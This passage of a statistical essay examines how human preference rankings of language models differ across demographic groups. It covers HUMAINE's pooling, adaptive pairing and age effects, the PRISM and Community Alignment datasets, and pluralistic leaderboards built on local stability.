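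The number of comparisons barely exceeds the number of participants, so few people can have voted more than once. Correlation between votes from the same person therefore matters little here, though it can greatly reduce a panel's effective sample size.

### What one stratum could show alone

The 28 models form 378 pairs. If a stratum's comparisons were spread evenly, each pair would have five to seven.

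Indirect comparisons help, but not enough to separate close models. In a stratum with 2,200 comparisons, about 1,980 would be decisive. The formula for evenly compared models then gives a standard error of about 41 points for the difference between two ratings. A pair chosen in advance is resolved only if the observed gap exceeds 80 points, a win rate of 0.61. If the true gap is 20 points, the weaker model would be rated higher 31% of the time.

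Some of the other questions are much less informative. On the trust, ethics and safety question, participants chose a tie 65% of the time, which leaves about 770 decisive votes in the same stratum. One model would need a win rate of about 0.68 against another for that question to distinguish them.

### Pooling and adaptive pairing

HUMAINE does not rank the models separately in each stratum. A single Bayesian model uses all the votes and gives each language model a baseline score plus adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics:

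A's advantage over B = difference in baselines + (difference in summed adjustments)/√3

The odds that A wins rather than B are e^(2 × advantage), and a separate parameter sets how often voters choose a tie. The model adds the demographic adjustments together, so it assumes that being over 55 has the same effect for Democrats and Republicans.

This is a form of partial pooling, and the analysis estimates one spread, τ, for each axis. The prior mean of τ is 1/12, which corresponds to adjustments of about 17 rating points. The sampling error of one model's rating in a single stratum is about 29 points, so at that τ a stratum's own deviation from the overall result gets a weight of about a quarter.

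Pooling makes the group rankings much less noisy because all 23,978 comparisons help estimate the baselines. The standard error of a difference between two baselines is about 12 points, compared with 41 in one stratum. But information about how a particular group differs from the rest still comes only from that group's own votes.

HUMAINE also chooses pairs adaptively. It runs a separate tournament for each stratum, using a version of TrueSkill, a rating system that favours matches with uncertain outcomes. Pairings depend on results within the stratum, so a model that is popular only with older people can still be paired with the leading models in their tournament.

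Adaptive pairing offers only a limited gain in precision. When all the models are nearly equal, the average variance of a score difference, weighted by how often each pair meets, is 4(M − 1)/N for M models and N votes, however the votes are distributed. Adaptive pairing can therefore make some differences more precise only by making others less precise. It also avoids lopsided matches, which carry less information, but it may give each group a different mix of pairs. If a single score per model does not describe all matchups, two groups with the same preferences could then get different rankings.

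### The reported rankings

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. If only one rival could plausibly be better, that probability would imply a lead of about 1.7 standard errors, slightly too small for a 95% interval to separate the two models. DeepSeek V3 ranked second. Magistral Medium, Grok-4 and Grok-3 followed with overlapping credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. Many models further down were statistically indistinguishable.

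Petrova and colleagues measure disagreement by the average distance between a model's rank in a group and its overall rank. This distance was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

Their main example is Magistral Medium, which fell with age in both countries:

| Age band | US rank | UK rank |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 1 | 2 |
| 55 and over | 5 | 10 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro moved the other way and ranked first among older people in both countries.

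The paper gives credible intervals for the overall scores but not for ranks within groups, so readers can't tell whether young Americans' preference for Magistral over Gemini is distinguishable from sampling noise. It also doesn't estimate how much ranks would differ between groups by chance if every group had the same preferences.

An appendix examines combinations of groups, such as age with ethnicity, but it analyses tie rates instead of rankings. It reports that interactions explain 7% to 41% of the variation in US tie rates between these combinations. The largest US interaction is 2.0 percentage points, but the smallest US combinations have about 170 comparisons each, so their tie rates have a standard error of about 2.4 points. Sampling error could therefore account for most of these interactions.

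Prolific's *HUMAINE*, which describes the first release, adds a consistency score for each model, based on how much the model's score varies across the 22 groups. The model that varies least gets 100, so some models would appear inconsistent even if every group had the same preferences.

### How much rank shift chance would produce

In two random orderings of 28 models, a model's position differs by 9.3 places on average. The shift of 2.8 places between age groups is far smaller, so the groups agree on much of the ranking. But this comparison doesn't show whether the remaining disagreement reflects real differences in preference. Testing that requires a baseline of groups that share the same preferences and differ only by sampling error.

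A rough baseline is possible if the models' scores follow a normal distribution. With a correlation ρ between a group's scores and the overall scores,

mean rank shift ≈ (M/π) × arccos((1 + ρ)/2)

When ρ is zero, this gives M/3, which matches the random-order result. HUMAINE's shifts correspond to correlations of about 0.90 for age, 0.97 for politics and 0.98 for ethnicity.

The shift due to chance also depends on how far apart the models really are. The next table assumes a stratum with 2,200 comparisons and no real differences between groups. The last column uses the weight given above, about a quarter.

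| Standard deviation of true ratings | Shift from one stratum's votes alone | Shift after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 3.1 places | 0.9 places |
| 75 points | 2.2 places | 0.6 places |
| 100 points | 1.7 places | 0.5 places |

Because HUMAINE pools across strata, an average shift of 2.8 places is at least three times what sampling error should produce. The same shift would be unremarkable if each stratum had been ranked separately. The shifts for ethnicity and politics also exceed what sampling error should produce after pooling, but by smaller margins that depend more on the assumptions.

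The age rankings still contain noise because a larger τ also lets through more sampling error. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 75 points, a shift of 2.8 places implies that sampling error accounts for about 30% of the variance in the estimated age adjustments.

A permutation test that shuffles age labels within each country would give a better answer than this calculation, and the data are public. Shuffling only among people who compared the same two models would preserve each tournament's mix of pairs.

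### Evidence for an age effect

The strata are similar in size, so group size does not explain why age has the largest effect. Tie rates also suggest a real difference in how age groups vote. Ties on the overall question rose from 9.7% among people aged 18–34 to 12.5% among those 55 and over, a difference of about four standard errors given about 4,400 comparisons in each band across the two countries. Older people may find the models harder to tell apart, although their separate tournaments could also have produced closer matches.

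Magistral falls in both the US and the UK, which is useful evidence because the two countries' votes come from different people. The two results are independent only if the analysis estimates the age adjustments separately for each country. Prolific's description of 22 group adjustments implies that it does.

Magistral is one of 28 models, and it appears in the paper because its ranks changed so much. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 75 points, a fall from 1st to 5th is a drop of about 77 points, and a fall from 2nd to 10th is a drop of about 87. Without pooling, the average of the two drops would be about 2.9 standard errors from zero, a p-value of 0.004. A Bonferroni correction for choosing the most striking of 28 models raises the p-value to about 0.12. The evidence is probably stronger than this corrected value suggests, because pooling had already reduced the differences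 between groups.

A better check would use all 28 models. The analyst could calculate each model's change in score between the youngest and oldest bands in each country, using unpooled votes, and then correlate the US changes with the UK changes. With no real age effect, the correlation should be close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.19. The correlation would be about 0.5 if real age differences were as large as the sampling error and the same in both countries. Petrova and colleagues do not report it.

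Many of the shifts may also be too small to matter. In the middle of a ranking with a standard deviation of 75 points, a shift of 2.8 places corresponds to about 19 rating points, or a win rate of 0.53. Prolific wrote that the demographic differences in the first release were not large enough to fundamentally alter the top of the ranking.

The evidence for age is much stronger than the evidence for the order of the other two axes, ethnicity and politics. In the first release, Prolific found moderate disagreement between ethnic groups and low disagreement between political groups. In the paper, which uses largely the same votes, the shift is slightly larger for political groups than for ethnic groups.

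A later update from Prolific, with nearly 27,000 participants and 29 models, still found that age was the largest source of disagreement. If that total includes the original 23,404 participants, only about 3,500 people were new, so the update is not an independent replication.

Even if the age effect is real, it may come from what people ask about. Participants chose their own topics, and health was the most common, at 12.9% of conversations. If older people asked about health more often, a model that handles health questions well would rise in their ranking. Prolific plans to analyse how topics interact with demographic factors.

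### Other preference data with voter demographics

Before HUMAINE, the best-known dataset of this kind was PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024). In late 2023, 1,500 participants born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale. The analysis converts these ratings into pairwise wins.

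Kirk and colleagues drew 100 participants at random 1,000 times and found that the scores of the top ten models varied considerably between samples. They also ranked the models by region. Palm-2 was four places lower among US participants than overall, Llama-7b was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7b was seven places higher in Africa.

A model's rank differs by 7.0 places on average between two random orders of 21 models, so even these highlighted moves are no larger than that average. Whether they exceed sampling error depends on the size of the regional groups. The main analysis does not compare each region with random groups of the same size, although the resampling procedure would make this easy.

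PRISM provides clearer evidence that people with different backgrounds raise different topics. Of the estimated links between a participant's identity and choice of topic, 11% were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older people, for example, talked more about elections and travel.

Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative US and UK samples, picked the model those people rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited the whole sample. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model. A model chosen using ratings from 100 men tended to suit other participants less well than one chosen using ratings from a representative 100 people.

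In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among four models, compared with 25% if all four were equally good. The paper takes this as a sign that no single model will satisfy everyone, but the same rate could arise if everyone slightly preferred that model and chose somewhat inconsistently.

*PRISM-X* (2026) still builds on these data because few datasets have the features needed to learn personal preferences. A newer source is the Community Alignment dataset, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). It has 233,319 comparisons from people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. It is designed for training models rather than ranking them, and its answers come from prompting a model for responses that reflect different values.

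Zhang and colleagues chose this design because ordinary answers can hide disagreement. When someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, some people would prefer a religious reply and others a secular one, but a vote between two secular replies can't show this difference. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people, who chose among answers written to express different values, and gave the same prompts to 21 language models. The models' English answers matched the values of only 41% of people.

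Small rank shifts between ethnic or political groups in HUMAINE are weak evidence that the groups want the same things, because the available models may not differ in ways that the groups disagree about.

Khalaf and colleagues reanalysed HUMAINE votes for 15 models by ethnicity and politics, but not by age. For each pair of models, they calculated how often two groups prefer different models. Two equally good models would produce a reversal about half the time by chance, so this measure also needs a baseline. They also repeated their lottery test on these votes. As with Arena's languages, the protective lotteries improved the worst-served group's win rate on the test votes and left the best-served group modestly worse off.

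That test may be easier than predicting the votes of new people. Khalaf and colleagues count 174,000 votes in HUMAINE, a total that probably includes each participant's answers to all five questions. If so, a random split can put some of a participant's answers in the fitting set and the rest in the test set. Splitting by participant would avoid this.

### Leaderboards for cohesive minorities

A single ranking can fail a minority even when there are enough votes to remove all sampling error. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models. In one population, 60% of people rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In a second population, preferences are more mixed, but every pair has the same win rate as in the first. Bradley–Terry ranks the models from a to f in both populations.

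If users try the top three models, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of the first population see only the three models they like least. Putting f in the top three would give that 40% their favourite while still including the majority's favourite.

Haghtalab and colleagues formalise this with local stability. A top-k list is locally stable if, for every model outside it, the share of users who prefer that model to all k models on the list is at most 1/k. In the first population, 40% prefer f to all of a, b and c, which exceeds the limit of one third. A ranking is locally stable if its top-k list is locally stable for every k.

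Their method builds the list in rounds, each time adding models that suit people poorly served by the earlier choices. It needs no demographic labels, so it can represent a group that cuts across age and ethnicity. It also produces one ranking for everyone instead of 22 noisy ones.

The method has to choose which models each person compares, so Haghtalab and colleagues tested it on simulated users. They took 20 models from Arena's 140k release and the 20 largest prompt categories, and treated each category's Bradley–Terry ranking as the typical preference of a group of users. The overall Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and top five when simulated users stayed close to their group's ranking, but did not violate stability at all when users varied widely within groups.

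This simulation treats the category rankings as exact. If the rankings of two categories differ only by sampling error, the simulation still treats the categories as two groups with consistently different preferences. Repeating the simulation with category rankings fitted to resampled votes would show how often the violations depend on chance.

The method also assumes that a person who prefers one model to another votes for it every time. In practice, a person's votes vary, so finding a divided population requires repeated votes from the same people. HUMAINE has about one comparison per participant, so it can be used to detect disagreement between its labelled groups but not hidden factions within them.

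To find out whether f belongs in the top three, a study would need each participant to compare f with a, b and c. If 40% of people truly prefer f to all three, a sample of about 540 would give a 90% chance of showing that this share exceeds one third. Each participant would also have to repeat some comparisons, because someone with no preference would have a one in eight chance of choosing f all three times.
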